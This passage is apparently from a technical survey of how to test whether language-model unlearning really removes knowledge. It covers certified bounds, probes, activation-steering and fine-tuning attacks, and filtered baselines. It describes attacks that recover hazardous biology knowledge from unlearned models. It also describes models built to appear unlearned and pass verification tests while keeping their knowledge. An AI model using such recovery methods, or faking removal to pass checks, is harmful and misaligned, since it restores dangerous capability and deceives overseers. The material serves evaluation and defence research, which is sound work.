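The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. A margin m that fails with probability at most δ needs ln(1/δ)/(2m²) independent trials, so a margin of half a percentage point with δ = 0.001 takes about 138,000 trials. For violent images from the unmodified SDXL-Turbo, a larger generator, the terms were 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.04, for a bound of 73.7% with 99% confidence. Only p₂, the 0.158, depends on the images, so a model that never produced a violent image would still get a bound of 57.9% with these classifiers.

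The main weakness is that the bound applies to embeddings drawn at random from the neighbourhood, while an attacker can choose which ones to use. Even with a leak rate of 1% over random embeddings, a few may leak every time, and an attacker would search for those. The neighbourhood is also narrow, since it extends in a single direction from each prompt. The testers ran 138,000 trials on 600 prompts by moving each one about 230 times. This satisfies the inequality for those 600 prompts but gives no guarantee for other prompts. Finally, the bound holds only if the classifiers' error rates are the same on the moved embeddings and new images as on the data used to measure them.

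In 32 of 36 combinations of generator, unlearning method and type of concept, the average bound was higher than the success rate of every attack. In the other four, at least one attack exceeded the bound. Mansi and colleagues attribute this to gibberish-like prompts outside the neighbourhood, which automated searches often produce. Some of the bounds are also surprisingly low. The lowest is 5.1%, and the margins alone account for 4 points of it. The formula could give that figure only if the two classifiers were nearly perfect on the ten art styles tested, but the paper puts their error rates on that generator at about 6% and 7%. The certificate is a useful estimate of leakage near known prompts, but it does not cover an attacker who searches freely.

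### What a finite set of queries cannot prove

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, argue that no finite set of black-box queries can certify removal if the tester has no retrained reference model and the candidate may be any model at all. Their argument is informal, but a short construction makes its core exact. Suppose a test sends n fixed prompts and accepts or rejects a model based on its replies. A sound test must accept a model R that never learned the target. Now consider a model that gives R's replies to those n prompts and the original model's replies to everything else. Its replies to the test are identical to R's, so the test accepts it too, even though it still gives the answer when someone words the question differently. Comparing its replies with those of a real reference model wouldn't help, because they would be the same on the n tested prompts.

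The argument applies only to tests that do nothing but query the model, and to candidates that may be built in any way. Yang and Yeung leave open whether a tester could certify removal with access to the weights, with knowledge of how the developer trained the model, for a restricted class of unlearning methods, or with adaptive or randomised queries. If the tester draws random prompts after receiving the model, the developer can't tailor replies to them, and the tester can estimate how often prompts of that kind leak, but would still miss rare prompts that leak.

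Yang and Yeung also measured how often such a deception works. They taught invented facts to small language models in 45 cells, one for each combination of nine models and five random seeds. For each cell, they also trained a matching reference model without the facts to be forgotten. Their screen compares a model's loss on those facts with its loss on similar facts it never learned. Both losses are measured relative to the base model, using wordings that did not appear in any training. The screen rejects a model if its loss on the facts to be forgotten is significantly lower. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44.

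Yang and Yeung then tested two models that only appeared to have forgotten. The first kept all its knowledge but lowered the output scores of the supposedly forgotten answers by a fixed amount. It passed the screen in 28 of 45 cells, and in 12 it passed the full set of tests that only run the model, including one that compares it with the reference. The second sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the untrained base model, and it passed the screen in 10 cells. Yang and Yeung don't treat 12 of 45 as a general success rate, because the cells come from a few related model families, but the result shows that a model can pass these tests with its knowledge intact. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that several output-based criteria can be met at once without disturbing the computation that produced the original knowledge.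 Yang and Yeung note that a fine-tuning test would expose their first model, because it relearns the facts immediately.

For developers who aren't trying to cheat, the wording of the test questions is a more common problem. Among unlearned models that looked adequate on the phrasings used in training, loss on fresh paraphrases of the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the loss on facts never learned. Unlearning had suppressed particular sentences while leaving the facts in the models. Test questions should therefore use wordings that the unlearning procedure never saw.

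### When to stop, and how to score

One confirmed leak refutes a claim that no attacker in the class can recover the target, so a tester who only wants to refute it can stop there. To support a claim, the tester should fix the budget before starting, based on a real attacker's resources, and report success at several points, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. If success is still rising at the end, the claim applies only to that budget. Stopping after a run of failures is a poor rule. If each query has a 0.5% chance of working, a tester who makes 100 queries has a 61% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 10,000 can expect about 50 successes.

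As with a set of probes, the tester should choose the best prompt using one part of the questions and score it on another. The tester should also try the same prompts on the original model, and with questions on subjects that the unlearned model should still know. If the original model also fails on a reworded question, the unlearned model's failure on it is no evidence of removal.

A rank test with too few facts can't detect a leak, however large. With m forgotten facts and n comparison facts, its smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, this is 1/70, or 0.014. Yang and Yeung screened up to 20 candidates in a cell, so they needed a p-value below 0.0025 after correcting for multiple tests. Their screen therefore excluded none of 820 candidates with four comparison facts, but 498 with 16. They recommend answering "uncertified"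 when a test lacks this power. They give the same answer for TOFU, where their screen rejected every candidate and a model can guess much about a forgotten author from the style of the others.

Wrong answers can reveal knowledge too. Suppose an unlearned model always avoids the right option on a four-choice question and picks at random among the other three. Its accuracy is 0%, which looks like perfect removal, but an attacker who asks 20 times and chooses the option that never came up will be right more than 99.9% of the time. A score well below chance is a sign of suppression. Unusual replies can also reveal what the developer removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) recovers the forgotten questions with text-only access and data the model was supposed to keep, and finds that the usual scores on the forgotten set don't predict how exposed a model is.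 If the removed material is a person's data, revealing that someone asked for its deletion may itself be harmful.

Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is s = K + (1 − K)/4, so K = (4s − 1)/3. The original Zephyr-7B's score of 66.5% corresponds to knowing 55% of the answers. The ELM model's score of 30.2% corresponds to knowing 7%, and its score of 57.1% after Hindi filler corresponds to knowing 43%. By this estimate, the filler restored about three quarters of what the unlearning had hidden. The formula treats every question as either known or unknown, so it misjudges a model that can rule out one or two options.

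The multiple-choice format can also hide knowledge. In Gupta and colleagues' attacks, multiple-choice prompts had the lowest success rate under every method (45% to 70%), while asking for the answer directly reached 77.5% to 82.5%. Testers should therefore include open questions, which need a different score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, looked for scores that rank unlearned models in the same order before and after an attack. Under jailbreaks, ROUGE-L was among the least stable. They recommend extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of the right answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Unlike a right-or-wrong score, extraction strength detects when a model won't begin an answer but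 can finish it.

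## Testing with access to activations

A tester with access to activations can read the values a model computes or change them while the model runs. The tester reads them by recording the hidden states and training probes on them, often at every layer and with the original model as a comparison. To change them, the tester alters the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) or the hidden states at some layer, then lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Anyone with the weights can do both, as can a developer testing its own closed model.

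Reading a model's activations can reveal information that the model computes but leaves out of its reply, though not knowledge in the weights that a plain question never activates. Changing the activations can bring out that knowledge too. The tester also doesn't need a separate decoder, because the model's later layers are already trained to turn hidden states into answers.

Reading activations and changing them both usually take less computation than searching over text. Reading takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per input, plus the fitting of a small classifier. Changing activations requires optimisation, but every number in a hidden state can change by any amount, so each step can use the gradient to adjust all of them at once. Text consists of discrete tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which substitution will help, so a search has to try many candidates. In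 Che and colleagues' implementation, perturbing embeddings or hidden states took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while two gradient-guided text searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes. Another text search, which uses no gradients, took only 630 forward passes, so changing activations does not always take less computation.

### Reading: an audit with paired probes

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) used probes to test five unlearning methods. Three of them, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, appeared in the prompting tests. The other two were gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and gradient difference, which adds a term to protect performance on the data to be kept. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the data came from TOFU and from MUSE, a benchmark built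 on BBC news articles and Harry Potter material.

Linear probes trained on every layer of the unlearned Llama models could still detect whether an input belonged to the forget set, after every unlearning method and on both benchmarks. Goel and colleagues call this "shallow unlearning".

To get from a probe's error rate to an amount of information, they cite Fano's inequality, but the version they use gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no label. In bits, it puts the error rate at or above H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − 1, where Z is the representation. A binary label has an entropy of at most one bit, so the right-hand side is never positive. A sharper version for two classes does work:

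I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e),

where e is the error rate and h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). If the classes are equally common and a probe errs on 10% of cases, the representation holds at least 0.53 bits about membership.

The second part of the audit compares the model before and after unlearning. Write Z₀ for an input's representation in the original model, Z₁ for its representation in the unlearned model, and Y for membership. Partial information decomposition splits what the two representations reveal about Y into four parts: what only Z₀ reveals, what only Z₁ reveals, what both reveal, and what an observer can learn only by combining them. Goel and colleagues call the first part unlearned knowledge and the shared part residual knowledge. The parts satisfy

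I(Y;Z₀) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge,

I(Y;Z₁) = information only in Z₁ + residual knowledge.

Two logistic probes on the final layer, one trained on Z₀ and one on Z₁, estimate the shared part. They must give the same prediction for every input, and a prediction that both probes can make must rest on information available in both models. The residual knowledge is H(Y) minus the lowest average cross-entropy that an agreeing pair can reach, and unlearned knowledge follows by subtraction. In practice, a penalty on the average difference between the two predictions enforces agreement.

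The table gives their TOFU results for Llama, in bits except for forget quality. The last column adds the two kinds of knowledge.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
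| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

Ranking the methods by residual knowledge gives the same order for Gemma and Qwen, and again on MUSE. Forget quality separates the methods less clearly. On Gemma, for example, NPO and SimNPO both have a forget quality of 0.73, but NPO leaves 0.23 bits of residual knowledge and SimNPO leaves 0.13.

The sums show a problem with the estimates. By the first equation, each sum should equal I(Y;Z₀), which depends only on the original model and so is the same for every unlearning method. But for Llama the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and it rises similarly for the other two families. A loose estimate of the residual wouldn't explain this, because if the residual were subtracted from a fixed total, any error in it would cancel in the sum. The ranking may well hold, but the individual figures aren't precise to two decimals. Anyone repeating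 the audit should estimate I(Y;Z₀) once and use that value for every method.

### Membership and content

A probe that predicts whether an author is in the forget set does not test whether the model retains facts about that author. If unlearning erased every fact about 20 authors but left the model declining questions about them, a probe could still identify the forget set perfectly. If the forget set is instead a random sample of authors the model can describe equally well, a probe tested on authors outside its training data will do no better than chance, even if the model can recite every biography.

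TOFU is close to the second case before unlearning begins. The original model learns all 200 authors in the same way, so nothing in its training distinguishes those that will later be deleted. A probe that separates the two groups in that model must be using the content of the questions, most likely the authors' names. A retrained model processes the same names, so a probe should be able to separate the groups there too, but Goel and colleagues report only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge for it. That figure is their best evidence that the measure tracks training rather than wording, but it is surprising enough to need an explanation. They report no such control for MUSE.

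Some unlearning methods may even make membership easier to detect. RMU moves the model's activations on forget-set text towards one fixed vector, and a linear probe can use this kind of difference. If the original model did not already reveal the same thing, this information would belong to Z₁ alone, and neither of the audit's two measures would include it. An attacker with only the unlearned model could still use all of it.

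The audit therefore suits removal claims about membership, which can matter for privacy. Testing a removal claim about facts requires a probe that predicts those facts.

### What the residual figure can prove

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator gives a lower bound, which they argue suits an audit because a high score is enough to fail a model. However, a low score isn't enough to pass one. In the earlier product example, Y = x₁·x₂ and a log-linear predictor learns nothing from (x₁, x₂). Suppose the original model represents Y directly and the unlearned model represents only x₁ and x₂. The best logistic probe on the unlearned model gives a constant prediction, and the agreement rule forces the other probe to give the same one. The estimated residual knowledge is then zero, though a nonlinear probe could recover the whole bit from either model. The estimate also covers only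 the final layer, so it gives little information about earlier layers. Because of these gaps, a residual near zero can't serve as the certificate of unlearning that Goel and colleagues suggest it could be, and they concede elsewhere that they can't offer certified guarantees.

Even a high score should be checked, because the lower bound assumes that the two probes agree exactly. Suppose the original model reveals one bit about membership and the unlearned model reveals none. With no penalty for disagreement, the first probe has a loss of zero and the second a loss of one bit. Their average loss is half a bit, so the formula gives half a bit of shared information when there is none. A weak penalty removes only part of this error, so the tester should report how much the probes still disagree.

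To show that residual knowledge matters in practice, Goel and colleagues correlated it with the success of two attacks on the unlearned models. One attack fine-tunes the model on a small set of harmless examples, and the other removes certain directions from its activations. They report correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for the activation attack, depending on the model family. Min-K%++, a membership test based on token probabilities, had lower correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for the activation attack. If these figures are ordinary correlations (the paper also calls them regression coefficients), residual knowledge accounts for between 20% and 50% of the variation in attack success. The data points also share model families and unlearning methods, so there are fewer independent cases than data points. The result supports using the audit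 to decide which models to attack first, but determining whether a given model leaks still requires an attack.

Goel and colleagues also use the paired probes as a safeguard. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of membership that the two probes assign to a question, the risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|),

and the system declines to answer when the score is high. One question about a supposedly forgotten author had p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.85, for a score of 0.82. For the RMU version of Llama, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered utility from 0.51 to 0.49. But p₁ comes from the original model, so the provider would have to keep and run the very model that still holds the deleted data. The safeguard also does nothing against an attacker with the weights, who can leave it out.

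### When probes for the facts find nothing

Li and colleagues' probes had the more relevant target, since they predicted which of the four options was correct. Li and colleagues trained the probes on half of the WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber questions and tested them on the other half, where they did little better than chance on RMU models. But Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, later raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 64.7% by changing its activations.

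Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which alters the weights of only three layers, perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it. The method's training objective shows how that could happen. In the version of their paper that uses the name RMU, training pushes activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random vector multiplied by a large constant, instead of toward the novice direction. The later layers then receive a large signal unrelated to the question. A probe trained on those activations finds little, but most of the weights that held the knowledge are unchanged.

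The probes may also have had too little data. Half of WMDP-Bio is about 640 questions, while each hidden state of Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new questions. The training may therefore have caused the failure, as with the nonlinear probes, so the tester should first check that the same probe succeeds on the original model.

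Łucki and colleagues avoided this difficulty with the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety training method that they used to train the model to refuse hazardous questions. All the models started from Zephyr-7B, and the table shows their accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

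| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading activations with the logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Text prefix found by automated search | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing directions from activations | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Reading activations exposed much of what the DPO model withheld but almost nothing in the RMU model, so a tester who only read them would have ranked RMU as the most thorough of the three methods. When Łucki and colleagues changed the activations instead, RMU was the easiest to undo.

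### Changing activations

Łucki and colleagues produced the last row by comparing the original and unlearned models' activations on questions about hazardous subjects. At each layer, they took the average difference and removed that direction from the activations while the unlearned model ran. RMU is vulnerable because it pushes the activations for every hazardous question towards the same vector, so one direction per layer captures most of its effect. A simpler attack by other researchers, which removes a single direction from all layers, reached 54.2%.

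This procedure doesn't change the weights, so the answers must come from knowledge they still hold. Removing the directions didn't harm the RMU model's general performance, as its score on the MMLU exam was 57.1% before and 57.3% after. The NPO model's score fell from 52.1% to 45.6%, so its weaker recovery on WMDP-Bio may partly reflect damage from the attack and doesn't prove that NPO removed more knowledge.

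Comparing the unlearned model with the original is a good test for developers, who have both. It is an unlikely attack, because an attacker who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues also describe a version that works without the original model.

Their results conflict with the audit's ranking. Goel and colleagues found the least residual knowledge in RMU models and about three times as much in NPO models, yet on WMDP-Bio the same kind of activation attack recovered far more from RMU than from NPO. The two studies used different models and targets, which may explain the conflict. Still, a low residual figure for membership in TOFU does not show that hazardous knowledge has been removed.

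In a latent-space attack, the attacker can also search for a perturbation, a vector added to the embeddings or hidden states, by using gradients to adjust it until the model answers a set of training questions correctly. A limit on the perturbation's length keeps it from overwhelming the rest of the computation, and is part of the attacker's budget, along with the number of passes and training questions.

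### Forced answers and the control for them

A strong enough perturbation can make a model output the right answer even if it lacks the relevant knowledge. On a four-choice question, an attacker who knows that the answer is C can push the last hidden state so far towards C that the model outputs C whatever the question was. If the attacker chose the push separately for each question, a model with no knowledge of biology would score 100%. The choice among four pushes carries two bits, which is enough to specify the answer, so all the knowledge comes from the attacker.

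Che and colleagues guard against this by making their attacks universal. They optimise one perturbation on 64 WMDP-Bio questions kept apart from the test, then apply it unchanged to every test question. Testing on separate questions is essential because an attack could otherwise succeed by storing the answers to its training questions. One vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can in principle store the answers to about 32,000 four-choice questions, and WMDP-Bio has 1,273.

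A perturbation could raise the score even on held-out questions without restoring any knowledge of biology. If the right option tends to be the longest, the perturbation may teach the model to prefer long options, which would help on new questions too. It could also fix a different problem, such as the model's failure to reply with one of the four letters.

To detect such gains, the tester can run the same attack on a filtered baseline, a model trained without the target data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, provides such models. The tester has to optimise a new perturbation for the baseline, using the same questions, length limit and number of passes, because a vector fitted to one model's activations has little meaning in another's. Suppose the attack raises the unlearned model's score from 26% to 50% and the filtered model's from 26% to 34%. Hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain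 8 of the unlearned model's 24 points of gain, so the remaining 16 are a better estimate of what the attack recovered.

Che and colleagues ran no filtered baseline in their unlearning tests, but their original model is a partial substitute. Their attacks on activations and weights raised its score from 70% to 71% at most. If those attacks could supply missing answers to new questions, they could have raised the score much further, since the model got 30% of the questions wrong. Forcing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the large gains on the unlearned models. The result is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a model that knows most of the answers may gain little from guessing by length.

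The filtered baseline also helps the tester choose the perturbation's length limit. With a small limit, the attack may be too weak to undo the unlearning. As the limit grows, the filtered model's score will eventually rise too, making a success against the unlearned model harder to interpret. The tester should therefore report both models' scores at several limits, and the unlearned model's general ability while the perturbation is active. Open-ended questions make it harder to force a correct answer, because a perturbation that favours one letter can produce the right choice by luck but is very unlikely to produce the name of a particular person or substance.

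## Testing with fine-tuning budgets

Anyone with a model's weights can continue to train it, and so can customers of a fine-tuning service. Che and colleagues reversed much of the unlearning they tested within 16 training steps. Some methods take more training to reverse, so a tester with weight access has to decide how much training to allow the attacker.

In a fine-tuning budget, the number of examples reflects how much text the attacker can collect. Steps are updates to the weights, and an attacker with few examples can reuse them to take many steps. The number of tokens measures how much text is processed, and for a given model it is the easiest of the three to convert into compute.

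The attacker also chooses how many parameters to train. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers takes less memory, but it isn't always a weaker attack. Deeb and Roger note that Tamper Attack Resistance, which is designed to withstand fine-tuning, is vulnerable to parameter-efficient training of this kind, so a tester should run both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

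Finally, the training data can vary in how closely it relates to the removed facts. An attacker may train on those facts, on other facts the developer removed at the same time, on general texts about the subject, or on unrelated text. Closer data usually shortens the attack but makes it harder to tell whether the training recovered the removed facts or taught them from scratch.

### Recovery or fresh learning

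Deeb and Roger criticise earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline. Without one, a tester can't tell whether knowledge that returns after, say, 100 fine-tuning steps was hidden or was removed and learned again. The tester can solve this by scoring only facts that the training data don't reveal, or by giving the same training to a model that never knew the target.

Deeb and Roger took the first approach in 2024. They unlearned sets of facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four fifths of each set (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157. One set covers the years of major twentieth-century events. Another is a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, because the original often tests the same information twice. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the result didn't depend on one wording. They tried six learning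 rates and up to six passes through the data, and kept the best result.

They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers) when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning helped little. Accuracy on the dates of events stayed high after retraining even when RMU had reduced accuracy on other material to 25%.

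The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge an attack recovers. If the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 53% after the attack. The correction for guessing described earlier lowers these scores to 47% and 37%, so the attack has recovered about 79% of the knowledge. A model with none of the knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%.

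To check that their training didn't teach the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out people, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of that difference is probably luck, since 31.2% was the highest accuracy they could get.

They also unlearned these birth years from models that had first learned them in fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers then had recovery rates below 35%. In a related experiment, the fine-tuned model knew 98% of the birth years. If the original model did about as well here, a model that had never learned the birth years would have a recovery rate of about 32%. These two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything, although they failed on facts from pretraining.

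Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught people's birth years to the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and made the model unlearn some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birth years it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on those it was meant to remember. Retraining on some of the forgotten birth years quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%.

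Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the design has limits. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also doesn't suit a capability such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

### A model that never saw the data

For a capability, the tester can compare the unlearned model with a baseline trained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of about 6,200 technical terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

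O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on scientific papers about hazardous biology for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models were not immune, but they resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the comparison safeguards, which were added after training. O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate for the attack, so a wider search might have found a stronger one.

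In one exception to their lead, the filtered models did surprisingly badly on multiple-choice questions when the attacker changed activations instead of weights. The same type of attack failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Such tricks are a problem on WMDP-Bio, where choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues made a subset without these questions. On this subset, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%. The researchers also trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents, to check whether the filtered models lacked practice with the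 format. Both scores rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap.

As with attacks on activations, a tester can use these models as a matched pair, applying an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and keeping the filtered one as the control. At each budget, the filtered model's score after the same fine-tuning shows how much a model with the same architecture and nearly the same training history can learn from the fine-tuning data. Producing such a pair is expensive (a $476,000 compute contract covered the project's pretraining runs), but O'Brien and colleagues have published theirs.

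The filtered model is still an imperfect reference. Its score on the harder subset is about ten points above chance, which may reflect general biology knowledge, remaining ways to guess the answers, or hazardous text that passed the filter. If it has some of the target knowledge, part of its improvement is also recovery, and the comparison understates how much of that knowledge the unlearned model still had.

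### Tokens to parity

A tester can set a target score and compare the budgets needed to reach it, rather than comparing scores at a fixed budget. Tokens to parity is the amount of training text an attacker needs to bring a model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. The tester can then divide this amount by the amount the filtered baseline needs.

In a hypothetical example, a filtered baseline needs 1 million tokens to reach parity and an unlearned model needs 200,000, a ratio of 0.2. Because the baseline had to learn the subject from the start, this ratio is good evidence that the unlearned model kept something useful. If the unlearned model also needed 1 million tokens, the ratio would be 1, and relearning would be no easier than learning from the start. At 5 million tokens, the ratio would be 5, and the unlearned model would be harder to teach than one never trained on the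 data.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a method may hide the knowledge and also slow down training. If the slowdown is large enough, the attacker may need more tokens than for the baseline even though the facts are still in the weights. A test with held-out facts can help detect this, but only if the attacker trains long enough to overcome the slowdown.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used this ratio to test whether a developer can do better than filtering. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents. The attacker trained each finished model on PubMed, a collection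 of biomedical papers, until its loss on new PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model.

The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. RMU was applied after filtering. Token filtering hides individual medical words as the model trains.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression | Ratio of suppression to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
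| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The ratio of 20 is only approximate, because each training step uses 40,960 tokens and the largest filtered model reached parity after about two and a half steps, compared with about 51 for the suppressed one. The ratio would be 26 if the filtered model had needed two steps and 17 if it had needed three. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the attacks with three random orders of the data but pretrained each model only once, so the figures don't show how much the result varies between pretraining runs. The growth with model size is clear, though, and RMU added only about one step at every size.

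A model can also match the unfiltered model's loss without matching its ability. When the models with 521 million parameters reached the same loss, all of them were still worse than the unfiltered model at predicting the right answers to medical exam questions. Loss on those answers was 1.54 higher for the filtered model and 2.32 higher for the suppressed one. An attacker who wants correct medical answers would therefore need more text than the table suggests.

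### The attacker's optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Glarou and Jaggi trained their main models with Muon, a recent optimiser, and gave the attacker the same one. An attacker who used AdamW, an older and very common choice, made slower progress against these models. A tester who used only AdamW would therefore have overstated the models' resistance.

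The choice of optimizer can change the ratio as well as the number of tokens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker using AdamW needs 0.2 million tokens for the filtered baseline and 4 million for the hardened model, a ratio of 20. If Muon reduces these to 0.1 million and 0.5 million, the ratio falls to 5. Much of the ratio measured with AdamW would then reflect how badly AdamW suits the hardened model, a problem the attacker could avoid by switching optimizers.

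Glarou and Jaggi also trained smaller models with AdamW and attacked them with AdamW. At 224 million parameters, undoing filtering took 0.19 million tokens and undoing suppression took 0.64 million, a ratio of 3.35 instead of 4.07. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's optimiser, because the pretraining optimiser and the strength of the suppression also changed.

Testers also have to search for the best learning rate separately for each model they compare. In the AdamW experiments with the smallest models, the attacker did best with a rate of 0.0005 against the filtered model and 0.001 against the suppressed one. At the lower rate, the suppressed model would have reached parity more slowly or not at all. Deeb and Roger found the same need for a search when they tested Representation Noising, a method meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning. After they searched extensively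 over learning rates and passes, their retraining reached the same accuracy on the treated model as on the original.

### Weight changes without target data

Some changes to the weights can restore unlearned knowledge without using any text about the target. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. Suppose a format allows only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantisation undoes the change. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites earlier work in which quantisation restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. Methods that make very small changes to preserve general ability are the most vulnerable.

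Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, to save memory or time. It could remove suppression that depends on small weights while leaving the suppressed knowledge intact. Quantisation and pruning take little computation, and ordinary users apply them without intending an attack. A tester should score the model at every level of compression that users are likely to choose, and score the original model at the same levels, because compression alone can lower accuracy.

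Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also undo removal by accident, for instance when a company adapts a model to its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the hazardous papers. One method they compared with filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Circuit breaking had hidden slightly more hazardous knowledge than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Training on WikiText quickly removed that protection but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

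Fine-tuning on unrelated articles brought back one model's knowledge of biological threats but taught the filtered models nothing about them. The filtered models serve as the control, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still hidden in that model's weights. When the fine-tuning text is unrelated to the removed knowledge, the tester hardly has to worry that the model learned it from the text.

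Unrelated and in-domain training can rank methods differently because unrelated training shows how easily suppression is undone, while in-domain training also shows how fast a model learns the subject. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, both kinds of training favoured filtering over circuit breaking, but only unrelated training left the filtered models unaffected. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered and suppressed models differ by a factor of 20 on PubMed text. Unrelated text might show no difference between them, since neither was trained to predict much medical text.

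The order could even reverse depending on the training text. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression makes fine-tuning harder even without filtering, but they suspect that a large unfiltered model could keep its medical knowledge despite it. Such a model might resist training on PubMed longer than a filtered one, but recover its knowledge after training on Wikipedia. All of their attacks use PubMed text, so their results wouldn't show this.

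### One budget or a whole curve

Ataee and Triantafillou tested every unlearned model with the same small fine-tuning attack. They trained the unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 of the documents used for unlearning, with LoRA and one learning rate, for five passes and at most 500 steps. If each document is one training sequence, five passes in batches of four take only about 63 steps. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the models regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

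| Unlearning methods | Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods, including Obliviate | Almost no change to the model | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Large change on hazardous text, small change on general text | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
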